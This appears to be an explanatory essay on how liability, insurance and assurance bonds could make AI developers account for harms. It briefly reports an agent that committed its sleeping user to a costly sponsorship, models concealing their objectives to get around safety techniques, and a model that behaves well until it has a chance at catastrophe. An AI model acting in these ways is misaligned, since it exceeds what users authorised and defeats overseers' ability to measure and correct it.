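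DES was the same drug whoever made it, but AI models differ in how readily they help criminals. Suppose three developers have 50%, 30% and 20% of the market, and the largest has safeguards that stop nine out of ten fraudulent requests. Its model would write about 9% of the fraudulent emails, but it would still pay half the damages. Its safeguards would lower all three developers' damages, so it would get only half the benefit of what it spent on them.

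*Beyond Market Share Liability* suggests that when some products are more dangerous than others, courts should divide the damages using evidence other than market share. For AI, they could test how often each model agrees to write a fraudulent email. That would reward careful developers, although criminals may use models in ways the tests miss.

Victims can't count on any version of market-share liability. Page (2019) surveyed the case law and found that some courts reject it and that those that accept it disagree about how it works. Geistfeld argues that more courts should accept it because it follows from a doctrine they already use. Under that doctrine, if two careless hunters fire and one of them hits a bystander, courts can hold both liable unless one proves that the other's shot hit. With AI, victims would first have to show that the developers were careless in letting criminals use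 their models.

When an AI agent causes harm, the victim may know which model was involved but not whose mistake led to the harm. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay that, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

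Yao proposes that courts use the agent's log to find the step that went beyond what the user had authorised. If the log is missing or incomplete, the court could hold the gap against the company that controlled the log. This would make it riskier for a developer to keep fewer records in order to reduce its expected liability. The proposal would do little for someone who lost $50, though, because an expert would still have to read the log.

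Even when the court can divide the blame, one of the careless parties may have no money. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, recommends joint and several liability where careless users and deployers of generative AI together cause a single harm. The victim could then collect the full damages from whichever party can pay. That raises *q* for a rich company, but it may also make the company pay for a customer's carelessness that it couldn't have prevented.

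### Losing money without being injured

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a payment network and shuts it down for a day. The network's owner can sue over its damaged computers. Shops that lost sales have a much weaker claim, because courts don't usually award damages in negligence for purely economic loss. If every shop could sue, so could its suppliers and their employees, and courts would have no obvious point at which to limit liability. Ramakrishnan describes tort law as society's most general legal mechanism for governing serious risks of *physical* injury.

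The shops' losses also overstate the cost to society. If they lose $100 million of profit but $70 million of it goes to shops that take cash, society loses $30 million. A court that rejects every claim lets the developer ignore that $30 million, while a court that accepts every claim makes the developer also pay for the $70 million that other shops gained.

Some statutes do protect people against financial loss. The renters can sue over high rents because antitrust law prohibits companies from fixing prices. Consumer protection law covers many losses from deception. Someone who loses money because a company was merely careless with an AI system has fewer options.

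### Harm that gives nobody a claim

If AI-generated lies make people trust elections less, every citizen is slightly worse off, but none has the concrete personal injury needed to sue in federal court.

*Visible to the Court* (Yu, Hutson and colleagues, 2026) compares 559 federal court opinions involving AI with a public database of AI incidents. Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale made up 8.5% of the incidents but had no clear counterpart in the opinions. Intellectual property was the subject of 135 of the opinions, while the closest incident category made up 0.2% of the incidents. The comparison is rough, since it leaves out state courts and cases that ended without a written opinion. But it fits the paper's explanation that plaintiffs favour claims that already have a clear legal basis or statutory damages.

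A statute can give someone the right to sue. After AI-generated calls imitated Joe Biden's voice, the League of Women Voters of New Hampshire sued those allegedly responsible under a law on automated phone calls. That law wouldn't have covered the same lie on a website. Public nuisance law is another option, and California is relying on it in its suit over OpenAI's agent testing. A state would have a harder time using it against political falsehoods, because the US Constitution protects many of them as free speech.

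### Victims in other countries

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. He never sued. Even in a case like his, with one victim and one false statement, someone has to decide which country's courts and laws apply.

Liability is harder to impose when companies in several countries contribute to the harm. In another of Tran's examples, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's open model, and the chatbot gives patients wrong information. The local company is easier to sue but may have little money. The American developer's responsibility is unsettled. Even if a local court ruled against the developer, the patients might still need an American court to enforce the judgment.

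Where victims live can therefore change how much care a company takes. If an injury costs the developer $1 million in the United States but $20,000 elsewhere, preventing it in the United States is worth 50 times as much to the company, although the patient suffers just as much elsewhere.

An international fund could pay victims whose own courts can't help them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, one such scheme compensated people injured by vaccines without making them prove fault. Tran questions whether taxpayers should finance a similar fund for AI, since private companies would keep the profits. A taxpayer-financed fund also gives developers no reason to be careful. A fund would deter them only if each developer had to contribute according to the harm its systems caused.

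### Should developers pay for lost jobs?

*Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* lists mass job loss among the diffuse harms AI might cause. Yu and Hutson found few federal opinions about it. This may not be a failure of the law, because a company doesn't normally owe anything to people who lose business to a better or cheaper product.

Suppose a translator charges $1,000 for work that an AI system can do for $100, and running the system costs its developer $50. If the translator can earn $600 from other work in that time, they lose $400, the client saves $900 and the developer makes $50, so society gains $550. If the developer had to pay the translator $400, it would lose $350 on a sale that left society better off. It could raise its price, but some clients would then go without a translation they would have bought for $100.

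The result changes if the translator can't find other work. The translator then loses the whole $1,000, which is $50 more than the client and the developer gain together. Long unemployment can also damage people's health and leave their skills out of date. These costs are likely to be greater when many people in one occupation lose their jobs at once, which gives society, but not the developer, a reason to want a slower release.

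Even so, lawsuits are a poor way to make developers account for job losses. A court would have to decide whether each person lost their job because of AI, a recession or a bad manager, and if it was AI, which company's model was responsible. Unemployment insurance and retraining can help people without a court having to settle those questions, and a tax on AI companies could pay for both.

Some people lose work because a company broke the law. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the plaintiff alleges that several employers used a Workday hiring system that was biased against applicants over 40. If that is true, the applicants have a claim even if the employers hired as many people as before.

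## Can insurers price the risk and make developers careful?

States make drivers carry liability insurance partly so that a driver with little money can still pay the people they injure. Compulsory insurance could do the same for AI companies. It might also make them more careful, because an insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them.

### How a premium could make a company careful

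Suppose a release carries a 10% chance of $200 million of harm, which the company would have to pay for in five years. An $8 million precaution would halve that chance, saving an expected $10 million. A company that discounts future payments at 10% a year values this saving at $6.2 million today, so it skips the precaution.

An insurer collects the premium now and invests it until it has to pay the claim. If it earns 4% a year, it needs $8.2 million today to have $10 million in five years, so it can charge a company that takes the precaution $8.2 million less. That discount just covers the cost of the precaution. The premium also comes out of this year's profits, when the executive who approved the release probably still works there.

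| The company's position | What the $8 million precaution saves it today |
|---|---|
| Uninsured, able to pay $200 million | $6.2 million |
| Uninsured, with only $20 million to lose | $0.6 million |
| Fully insured, premium falls if it takes the precaution | $8.2 million |
| Fully insured, same premium either way | Nothing |
| Same premium either way, but the company pays the first $50 million | $1.6 million |

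Insurance makes the most difference to the company with only $20 million to lose, but that company has little reason to buy it. Full cover would cost about $16 million and remove a risk that costs its shareholders about $1.2 million. A government would probably have to require the company to buy insurance.

Even an accurate premium is based on the claims an insurer expects to pay, not on the harm it expects the product to cause. If only 2% of victims will collect, the insurer charges for 2% of the harm. Insurance can therefore help when companies are judgment-proof or payments are far in the future, but it doesn't raise *q*.

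### How insurance could make a company less careful

People tend to take less care when someone else bears the loss, which economists call *moral hazard*. In the table, a fully insured company whose premium never changes gains nothing from the precaution. Making the company pay the first part of any loss restores some of the incentive, but not enough in this example to justify the precaution.

Insurers have other ways to limit moral hazard. They can inspect the company, require particular safety practices, refuse to insure it, or deny a claim if the company broke the policy's terms. They also sometimes fund safety research or lobby for stricter regulation, since both can reduce the claims they pay.

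The evidence that this works is mixed. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) studied leaks from underground fuel tanks. When a state stopped paying for cleanups through a government fund and left owners to buy private insurance, costly leaks fell by more than 20%. Private insurers charged more for old, leak-prone tanks, so owners replaced or closed them. But *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2004) found that car insurance led to more deaths on American roads. An insurer can check a tank's age much more easily than how carefully someone drives.

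Insurers can also save money by helping a company avoid liability. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found that the lawyers who manage a company's response to a data breach are often chosen by its insurer and may tell investigators not to write down their findings. That makes the company harder to sue, but also makes it harder to learn from the breach.

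### Where could insurers improve on liability alone?

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) proposes a way to predict which effect will be stronger. Trout first asks what would keep an uninsured company from taking enough care, and then whether insurers could correct it. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which has an interest in selling AI insurance but did not fund the paper.

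Insurers add the least where customers already punish carelessness, since people may stop buying a product that hurts them. Companies face less commercial pressure to protect strangers, so Trout expects insurance to do the most good for catastrophes that harm people other than the customer.

Trout finds several reasons why frontier developers may take too little care, including that their founders may be overconfident. If a developer thinks a release has a 1% chance of doing $10 billion of harm but its insurer thinks the chance is 5%, a premium of at least $500 million makes the developer act on the higher estimate. This helps only if the insurer's estimate is better, but the developer knows much more about its own model than the insurer does.

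Developers may also spend too little on safety research because rivals can use the results. If a $100 million research project would cut the expected liability of each of five developers by $40 million, none of them would pay for it alone. A single insurer that covered all five would save $200 million in expected claims, so it would have a reason to fund the project. The insurer would also care about an accident that damaged the whole industry's reputation if it led customers to stop using AI, and so to stop buying cover.

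Another problem is that a company may expect the government to rescue it after a disaster. But the company pays its insurance premium before any disaster, so its hope of a rescue doesn't lower the premium unless the insurer expects a rescue too.

Insurance does less to curb the race to release first, which Trout also lists. In the earlier example, a month's delay costs the company $1 billion in market value but would cut even a perfectly accurate premium by only $0.5 billion, so the company would release anyway. If insurance were compulsory, an insurer could stop the release by refusing to sell the company a policy. But an insurer that can charge $1 billion for a risk with an expected cost of $1 billion has little reason to refuse, unless the worst case could bankrupt it.

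### Are insurers in a position to do it?

Trout says the answer depends on who buys the insurance, what kind of risk it covers, who sells it and how much the sellers compete.

There are only a few frontier developers, and each would pay a large premium, so an insurer could afford to have engineers study each one closely. But the engineers would be assessing risks that the developers themselves struggle to measure. Anthropic's prospectus says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It warns that this may reduce the company's ability to measure how well aligned its models are.

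The risk itself is difficult to insure in nearly every way that Trout considers:

- Liability claims can arrive years after an insurer sets the premium, and their size depends on what courts decide in the meantime.
- Outsiders can change the risk. Criminals may find new uses for a model, and plaintiffs may ask for more when they know an insurer will pay.
- The risk changes quickly. OpenAI released three models in September 2026 alone, while liability policies usually last a year.
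- The worst losses are huge and rare, so an insurer can't learn their frequency from past claims.
- AI agents are new, and an insurer has few similar products to compare them with.

Large potential losses also give an insurer a strong reason to watch its customers. An insurer that might have to pay $10 billion can justify spending $50 million on inspections, while one whose policy pays at most $10 million can't.

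A general insurer may not hire AI specialists for what would be a small part of its business. A company could instead set up a *captive*, an insurer that it owns. A pure captive insures only its owner, so the company's shareholders still bear any loss, and no outsider with money at stake inspects the company. Trout would not let developers meet an insurance requirement this way.

Competition between insurers normally benefits customers, but it can lead to underpricing when nobody knows the risk. If ten insurers estimate a fair premium and are right on average, the cheapest offer comes from the one that most underestimates the danger. An insurer that demands expensive precautions may also lose customers to one that doesn't. Trout therefore favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. It would cover a few major developers for catastrophic risks that ordinary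 policies exclude.

That arrangement could let a single insurer effectively decide who may release a frontier model. If the developers owned the insurer, they might agree on standards that suited all of them, or use it to keep out new competitors. Each developer would also have to show its safety problems to an organisation that its rivals partly owned.

Trout expects that such an insurer won't appear unless the law requires developers to buy this kind of cover. Trout thinks requiring every AI company to buy a small policy would be worse, because it would mostly cover routine accidents, which customers and ordinary liability already discourage.

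### What can AI companies buy today?

Many insurers are trying to reduce their exposure to AI. Verisk writes standard policy wording that many American insurers use. Since January 2026, it has offered them clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which cover businesses for injuries and property damage. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability, covering almost any use of AI. These clauses apply only if an insurer adds them, so some companies still have cover under older or broader wording. Such unclear cover can be worse for deterrence than either explicit cover or an explicit exclusion, because an insurer that doesn't know it is covering AI won't charge for the risk or inspect how the company manages it.

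When an insurance policy excludes accidents involving AI, the business that uses the AI has to pay for them itself. A business that can afford to pay then has a stronger incentive to be careful than it had with insurance, but if it can't pay, victims may get nothing.

Other insurers have started to sell AI cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London introduced a policy for claims that arise when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The policy might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, but might not if the chatbot worked as well as ever and still hurt someone. That same year, AIUC offered up to $50 million of cover to companies that deploy AI agents, after testing the agents against its own safety standard.

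The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the amount was much lower. The table shows the share of some known and hypothetical claims that $300 million would pay. It assumes the policy covers the claim, which it often would not.

| Claim | Amount | Share that $300 million would cover |
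|---|---|---|
| Tesla's part of the compensation in the Benavides case | $42.6 million | All |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion | 20% |
| Meta's payments to the states, without the conditional part | About $12.2 billion | 2.5% |
| A million deaths at $1 million each | $1 trillion | 0.03% |

The table leaves out the $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Some states, including California and Florida, generally don't let a company insure against punitive damages for its own misconduct. Companies that can pay therefore face the full threat, but the rule would be a problem for Weil's proposal to use punitive damages to deter uninsurable catastrophes, because a company that can't pay punitive damages would need insurance for them to be deterred.

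### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance also did not cover all of the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic therefore paid part of the settlement itself, even though copyright infringement is an old and well-understood kind of wrong.

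Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that insurers might also lack the expertise. Companies have a reason to emphasize risks in a prospectus, because shareholders may sue over a risk left out. But industry figures support the warning. The broker Aon estimates that the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had about $715 billion of capital at the end of 2024. Harm of $1 trillion would exceed all of that capital, which also has to cover hurricanes, earthquakes and everything else reinsurers insure.

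Sellers also reports that Anthropic has given some uncapped indemnities, promises to cover another party's losses without limit. When a developer indemnifies its customers, it takes on the cost of an accident, and it is the company best able to fix the model. That should improve deterrence, but one fault could then bring claims from many customers at once. Such promises are unusual. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, observe that AI providers often refuse responsibility for the wider losses their products cause, which leaves users to bear them.

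Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that it can't be sure its contracts will protect it. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* says the company warned of large claims if its agents cause harm while acting for users, because the law on who is responsible for the agents' actions is unsettled. An insurer has to guess how that law will be settled before it can set a premium.

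Anthropic also disclosed the rising cost of directors' and officers' insurance, which covers managers who are sued personally, according to Sellers. This insurance weakens the effect of a suit like Florida's against Altman, because the manager may not have to pay. But the company pays the higher premium, so it may watch its managers more closely.

Anthropic hardly needs insurance to pay ordinary claims. Mowshowitz says it had $131 billion on hand before the share offering. That is more than 400 times OpenAI's reported cover. Low coverage limits keep moral hazard small, since a company with $300 million of insurance would still lose $1.2 billion in a $1.5 billion settlement. But an insurer with so little at stake can't justify much inspection, and a developer this rich can go without cover if it dislikes the conditions.

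### When one model fails everywhere at once

Insurance works by pooling risks that are mostly independent. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance each year of losing $1 million to a faulty AI agent. If their agents fail for unrelated reasons, about 100 will have a loss in a given year, and the total will nearly always be between $70 million and $130 million. An insurer that collects $14,000 from each business has $140 million, enough to cover the losses in all but the very worst years.

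Now suppose that all 10,000 use the same model, and that there is a 1% chance each year that an update makes every agent fail. The expected annual loss is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one. Selling more policies increases the loss in a bad year.

Real losses would be a mixture of the two. Xu and colleagues work out what happens as the number of policies grows. Let *s* be the chance of a shared failure, *m* the average loss per policy in a normal year and *M* the average loss per policy in a year with a shared failure. The variance of the average loss then approaches:

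*s*(1 − *s*)(*M* − *m*)²

The number of policies does not appear in the formula, so adding customers can't reduce this part of the risk. With *s* at 1%, *m* at $10,000 and *M* at $1 million, the expected loss per policy is about $20,000. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, stays near $100,000 however many policies are sold. If every failure were independent, a million policies would cut the standard deviation to about $100.

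In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did something similar, crashing about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that the crash cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover only 10–20%. Those computers only stopped working, whereas an AI agent that kept running after a bad update could delete data or send money to the wrong place.

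Insurers can limit their payouts for a shared failure, reinsure against it or exclude it from cover. But reinsurers may be exposed to the same model through several insurers, and an exclusion removes cover where victims would most need it. Insurers could also charge businesses more for using the most popular model. That would encourage businesses to use different models, but it might push some towards a less careful developer. Xu and colleagues suggest that the government may have to cover some shared losses.

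### What could an insurer learn from an agent's records?

An agent leaves a *trace*, a record of the messages it sent and the tools it used. Xu and colleagues propose that insurers set premiums from these traces instead of charging every user of a model the same amount. The same model can do little damage if it only reads documents but may be able to empty a bank account in another job.

Their method scores each action on how hard it is to reverse, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, when it happens in the task and how clearly the agent caused it. Irreversibility multiplies the rest of the score, so an action that only reads data scores zero because there is nothing to reverse. The method then combines the score with the customer's assets and the policy's terms to estimate the claim.

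For example, suppose a task has a 1% chance of causing a $500,000 loss. The customer pays the first $50,000 and 10% of what the policy would otherwise cover, and the policy's limit is $300,000. If the insurer discounts the claim by 20% because the trace may not prove that the agent was responsible, its expected payment is:

1% × 80% × 90% × $300,000 = $2,160

Among simulated customers, this method cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 per task. When everyone paid the same, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000, and some financial users received a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000. Experts accepted 295 of the 300 labels they checked.

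Part of the improvement comes from the simulation's design, because rules written by the researchers also determined the simulated losses. No insurer yet has a history of settled claims over AI agents to test the rules against. On real coding tasks, the score identified the riskier of two runs about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network reached 68%, but its scores would be harder to explain to a customer who disputed the premium.

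Xu and colleagues also point out that an accurate premium only moves a loss from one party to another. To prevent losses, someone has to act on the trace before the damage happens. They tested a system that called for human review when the expected saving exceeded the cost of the review. On 1,000 real coding traces, the system cut the average estimated loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. An insurer could require such reviews, much as a fire insurer requires sprinklers.

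Insurers can use the method only when an agent has a defined job and limited permissions, because they need to compare one task with another. Xu and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose agent is not insurable by itself. Frontier developers sell that kind of agent, and their customers choose its jobs. Traces may therefore be more useful for insuring the hospital or bank that uses an agent than for insuring the company that built it.

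An insurer can also learn little from traces about harms that don't look like a bad action. For example, a long conversation may worsen someone's delusions without the model using any tools. And if a model behaves well until it has a chance to do something catastrophic, its past traces will make it look safe.

### Nuclear power's compulsory insurance

The United States already has a system for insuring nuclear power, an industry whose worst accident could be too large for insurers. When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, private insurers would sell only $60 million of liability cover for a reactor. The government promised another $500 million and limited the industry's liability to the total of $560 million. Congress later replaced the government's money with payments from the industry.

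For a large reactor, the Act now works as follows:

| Part of the damages | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| First part | The plant's private insurers | $500 million |
| Next part | Every reactor operator, through retrospective premiums | About $166 million per reactor, or $15.8 billion from 95 reactors |
| Anything more | Nobody has to pay; Congress must consider further help | No fixed amount |

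Operators owe retrospective premiums only after an accident, and they pay at most about $25 million a year for each reactor. Together, the two kinds of cover provide about $16.3 billion. In 2024, Congress extended the Act until the end of 2065.

The Act also makes it easier for victims to collect compensation. The operator's insurance covers its suppliers too, so victims don't have to work out which company made a faulty part. After a serious release of radiation, the operator can lose the right to argue that it wasn't careless. Trout finds that insurers regulate best under rules like these, which hold one party responsible without proof of fault. The insurer then knows whom to inspect, and it can't save money by helping several defendants blame each other.

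Nuclear plant operators have never had to pay a retrospective premium for an accident. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, private insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

### Did the Act make reactors safer?

There are good reasons to think insurance could have made nuclear plant operators more careful. Insurers inspect the plants they cover and adjust their premiums. Each operator also has some reason to worry about safety at other operators' plants, because an accident at any plant could cost it $166 million for each reactor it owns.

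After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and grades them. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that insures plants against damage, takes INPO's findings into account. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees argues that INPO helped make American reactors much safer.

The retrospective premiums probably don't explain this change. Operators already faced them in 1979, but the maximum was only $5 million per reactor, far less than they could lose in other ways. Cleaning up the damaged reactor cost about $1 billion, and another accident might have led the government to close other companies' plants. Federal regulators also tightened their rules after the accident. The nuclear industry shows that companies will inspect each other when one company's accident could ruin them all, but not that liability insurance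 would be enough to make them do it.

The cap may even have weakened deterrence for large operators. Suppose a company worth $50 billion owns ten reactors, and one of them causes $40 billion of damage. Its insurers pay the first $0.5 billion, and the company owes at most about $1.7 billion in retrospective premiums. Without the cap, it might have had to pay for nearly all the damage above its insurance. Even with the cap, it would lose the reactor, which gives it another reason to be careful.

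Critics call the cap a subsidy because operators don't pay for insurance against damage above it. That damage could be large. In 2016, Japan's government put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at ¥21.5 trillion, about $190 billion at the time, although part of that was for dismantling the plant. Economists disagree about what the cap is worth. Dubin and Rothwell (1990) estimated about $22 million per reactor each year. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) revised that calculation and got $2.3 million, and the Congressional Budget Office (2008) put it at about $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of power from a new reactor.

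If the lowest estimate is right, the subsidy is small and operators would have built much the same plants without it. But the highest estimate is more than 35 times the lowest, even though the industry had already run reactors for decades. An insurer pricing an AI catastrophe would have much less experience to draw on.

Five frontier developers could raise the same $15.8 billion if each agreed to pay $3.2 billion after an accident. That is about 0.2% of the value of a $1.5 trillion company, so the developers could afford far more than reactor operators pay. But if Congress also copied the $16.3 billion cap, victims of a $1 trillion catastrophe would be entitled to less than 2% of their losses. Congress would need a way to make developers join. To keep its federal licence, a reactor operator has to show that it is insured, but American AI developers don't need a licence to release a model.

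## Would money posted in advance, or shared liability among rivals, work better?

An *assurance bond* is money that a company hands over before it starts a risky activity and loses if harm follows. Cornwell and Costanza (1994), in *An experimental analysis of the effectiveness of an environmental assurance bonding system*, compare it to the deposit on a glass bottle. Customers pay the deposit in advance and get it back when they return the bottle, so the shop doesn't have to find out who throws bottles in the street.

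### How an assurance bond works

In *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*, Costanza and Perrings (1990) designed the bond for environmental damage that nobody can predict. A company would pay ordinary charges for the damage it was known to be doing, and post a bond equal to the best current estimate of the largest damage it might do. A regulator would set the amount with advice from independent scientists. The money would earn interest in an escrow account that the company couldn't touch.

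If damage occurred, the money would pay for repairs and compensate victims. The company would get the bond back, with part of the interest, only if it proved that the damage had not happened and would not happen.

Suppose a regulator decides that a new AI model could plausibly cause up to $50 billion of harm. The developer posts a $50 billion bond in escrow and releases the model. If the model causes $8 billion of harm in its first year, victims receive $8 billion from the account, leaving $42 billion for the developer to recover. With full insurance at a fixed premium, the same harm would have cost the developer nothing beyond the premium. Under the bond, the developer pays for every dollar of harm up to $50 billion, and the money remains available even if the developer has spent the rest of its cash or its share price has collapsed.

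Companies can often meet a bonding requirement without handing over cash. *Ecologic* (Kysar, 2010), a law article about bonds for nanotechnology, describes two alternatives. In a surety bond, an outside company charges a fee to guarantee the payment. In a "self bond", a company that passes a financial test only has to promise to pay.

| | Who pays at first | Who should bear the loss in the end | If the company goes bankrupt |
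|---|---|---|---|
| Cash in escrow | The company | The company | The money is still there |
| Surety bond | The surety | The company, which normally has to repay the surety | The surety bears the loss |
| Self bond | The company | The company | The government has to claim against what is left |
| Insurance | The insurer | The insurer, apart from any deductible | The insurer still pays |

Kysar prefers surety bonds because they usually cost companies less and because a surety would charge more for a dangerous project than a safe one. But a surety can recover little from a bankrupt company, so for a catastrophe it faces much the same pricing problem as an insurer.

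A bond also gives a company a reason to learn about the risk. Perrings, in *Environmental Bonds and the Incentive to Research*, considers activities so new that there are no past outcomes to estimate probabilities from, so the only information about these activities comes from research done in advance. DuPont's executives put off studying PFOA because the results could have helped people sue. If DuPont had posted a bond against the worst plausible harm, it would have needed such a study to get its money back.

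It is hard to decide when an AI developer has shown enough to get its bond back. An inspector can look at a restored mine and release the bond, but a developer has no comparable way to show that a model will never help someone build a weapon. If the developer has published the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine what the model does, other people can keep running copies after the developer withdraws its own. The regulator might then have to hold the bond indefinitely or return it while the danger remains.

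Cornwell and Costanza tested the incentive with a computer game. Thirty-six people, including government staff, students and scientists, played it 101 times. Each ran a simulated firm for 60 years, choosing how much to produce and how much to spend on reducing waste. For the first 20 to 40 years, the firm paid uncertain penalties after doing damage. The game then switched to a bond, and players earned more profit for each unit of waste. That held even after the researchers adjusted for the bond's advantage in the simulation without human players.

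The result is weak evidence about real companies. Players always faced the bond second, after decades of simulated practice, and nobody lost real money. Cornwell and Costanza also expected the bond to help most when penalties were most uncertain, but found no clear sign of this.

### Governments have asked for too little

*Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991) draws on labour economics, where a worker could post a bond and lose it for shirking. It discusses three limits: moral hazard, liquidity constraints and legal restrictions. The employer could keep the bond by falsely accusing the worker, the worker may not have the money, and a court may refuse to enforce a forfeit much larger than the employer's loss. Like the employer, a government holding $50 billion of a developer's money might want to keep it, and so be slow to accept that the model was safe.

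A 1977 federal law requires American coal companies to post a bond for restoring the land before they start digging. Kysar writes that mining bonds have repeatedly disappointed, chiefly because regulators were unwilling to demand enough money. Colorado's Summitville Mine used cyanide to extract metal, and the cyanide contaminated the water. The clean-up cost more than $150 million, but the bond was only about $5 million. The mine's owner and its parent company both went bankrupt and left the site to the state.

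Kysar cites a 1986 study by Congress's auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office, of 556 mines for metals and other hard minerals on federal land. Only one operator had been required to post a bond.

Oil and gas wells have the same problem. In 2019, the minimum bond for a whole lease on federal land was $10,000, unchanged since 1960. The auditors reported that year that bonds averaged about $2,100 per well, while plugging a well and restoring the site cost roughly $20,000 to $145,000. At the low end of that range, a company that walks away from a well forfeits about $2,100 and saves about $20,000. Indonesia's government also set logging companies' bonds at a fraction of the cost of replanting, and many companies gave up the bond instead of replanting.

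Self bonds, which rest on a company's own promise to pay, can fail when governments need them. When the coal company Alpha Natural Resources filed for bankruptcy in 2015, Wyoming was relying on the company's promise to cover $411 million of restoration. The state settled for a priority claim of up to $61 million. A frontier AI developer worth $1.5 trillion would easily pass a test of its finances, but the catastrophe it had promised to cover could also leave it unable to pay.

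The overall record is better than these cases suggest. Even a bond that covers a tenth of a clean-up gives the public some money when the company has none. In *Financial responsibility for environmental obligations*, Boyd (2002) reviewed American rules that require companies to show they can pay for environmental damage. He concluded that the rules had significantly increased deterrence and cost recovery, though they could be improved.

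Setting the sum would be harder for AI than for mining. A regulator can estimate the cost of restoring a mine from what it cost to restore earlier ones. The worst plausible outcome of an AI release could cause $50 billion or $10 trillion in damage, depending on which expert the regulator believes. No developer could post $10 trillion, so requiring that much would amount to a ban.

Kysar still defends worst-case bonds. He argues that if no surety will guarantee the bond at a price the company will pay, that is powerful evidence that the possible harm is large compared with the benefits. But a surety may refuse simply because it can't estimate the risk. And what a company will pay depends on its own profit, which leaves out much of what customers would gain from the release.

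### What does it cost to lock up $50 billion?

Suppose investors expect a developer to earn 10% a year on their money, the escrow account pays 4%, and the developer has a 1% chance each year of forfeiting the whole bond.

| | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Return that investors expect on $50 billion | $5 billion |
| Interest from the escrow account | $2 billion |
| Net cost of locking up the money | $3 billion |
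| Expected forfeit | $0.5 billion |
| Saving from a precaution that halves the chance of forfeit | $0.25 billion |

The developer pays the $3 billion whether or not it is careful, so the cost might deter it from releasing the model at all, without making a release safer. But if careful testing persuaded the regulator to return the bond a year early, the developer would save $3 billion, 12 times what it saves in expected forfeit by taking the precaution. The rules for returning the bond can therefore give the developer more reason to be careful than the threat of forfeiting it.

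The $3 billion estimate is probably too high for a rich developer, because posting the $50 billion costs little if the developer would have kept it in safe investments anyway. Anthropic held about $249 billion after its share offering, including what it had before, so it could post $50 billion from cash. A start-up would have to raise the money first, and might not find anyone willing to provide it.

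Even a large bond deters only up to its own size. Take a company that can pay at most $100 billion, with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm and a 30% chance that a court would then make it pay. Its expected liability is $0.3 billion. If it must post $50 billion of its money as a bond that it is certain to forfeit after the harm, it expects to pay:

1% × ($50 billion + 30% × $50 billion) = $0.65 billion

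The bond more than doubles what the company expects to pay, because victims can collect the first $50 billion without winning a lawsuit. But the expected harm to society is $10 billion, so a precaution that halves the risk is worth $5 billion to society, and the company will still spend no more than $0.325 billion on it.

### Would a bond slow a race?

In Tan's model of two rivals racing to deploy AGI, the cost of a shared catastrophe drops out of the decision to go first, because both rivals suffer it. Tan proposes making the leader post capital before it deploys, so that it has something to lose that its rival doesn't. An independent custodian or a separate legal entity would hold the money. If *K* is the amount posted, the leader now expects:

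(1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)(*C* + *K*) − *I*

The other symbols are the same as before: *V* is the value of the system, π the chance that it is safe, *S* the follower's share, *C* the loss each rival suffers in a catastrophe and *I* the cost of deploying. The follower's payoff doesn't contain *K*. Setting the two payoffs equal gives the value at which rivals start to deploy:

*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*K*) / (π(1 − 2*S*))

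With π at 90%, *I* at $10 billion and *S* at zero, rivals that post no bond deploy once the system is worth about $11 billion. A $50 billion bond raises that threshold to about $17 billion. It would take a $1 trillion bond to raise it to $122 billion, the point at which deploying would pay for itself without a race.

The formula assumes that the leader loses the bond only if the system turns out to be unsafe, which has a 10% chance here. But in the text, Tan says the leader would forfeit the bond for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. Tan chooses this trigger because nobody would be left to collect the bond after an existential catastrophe.

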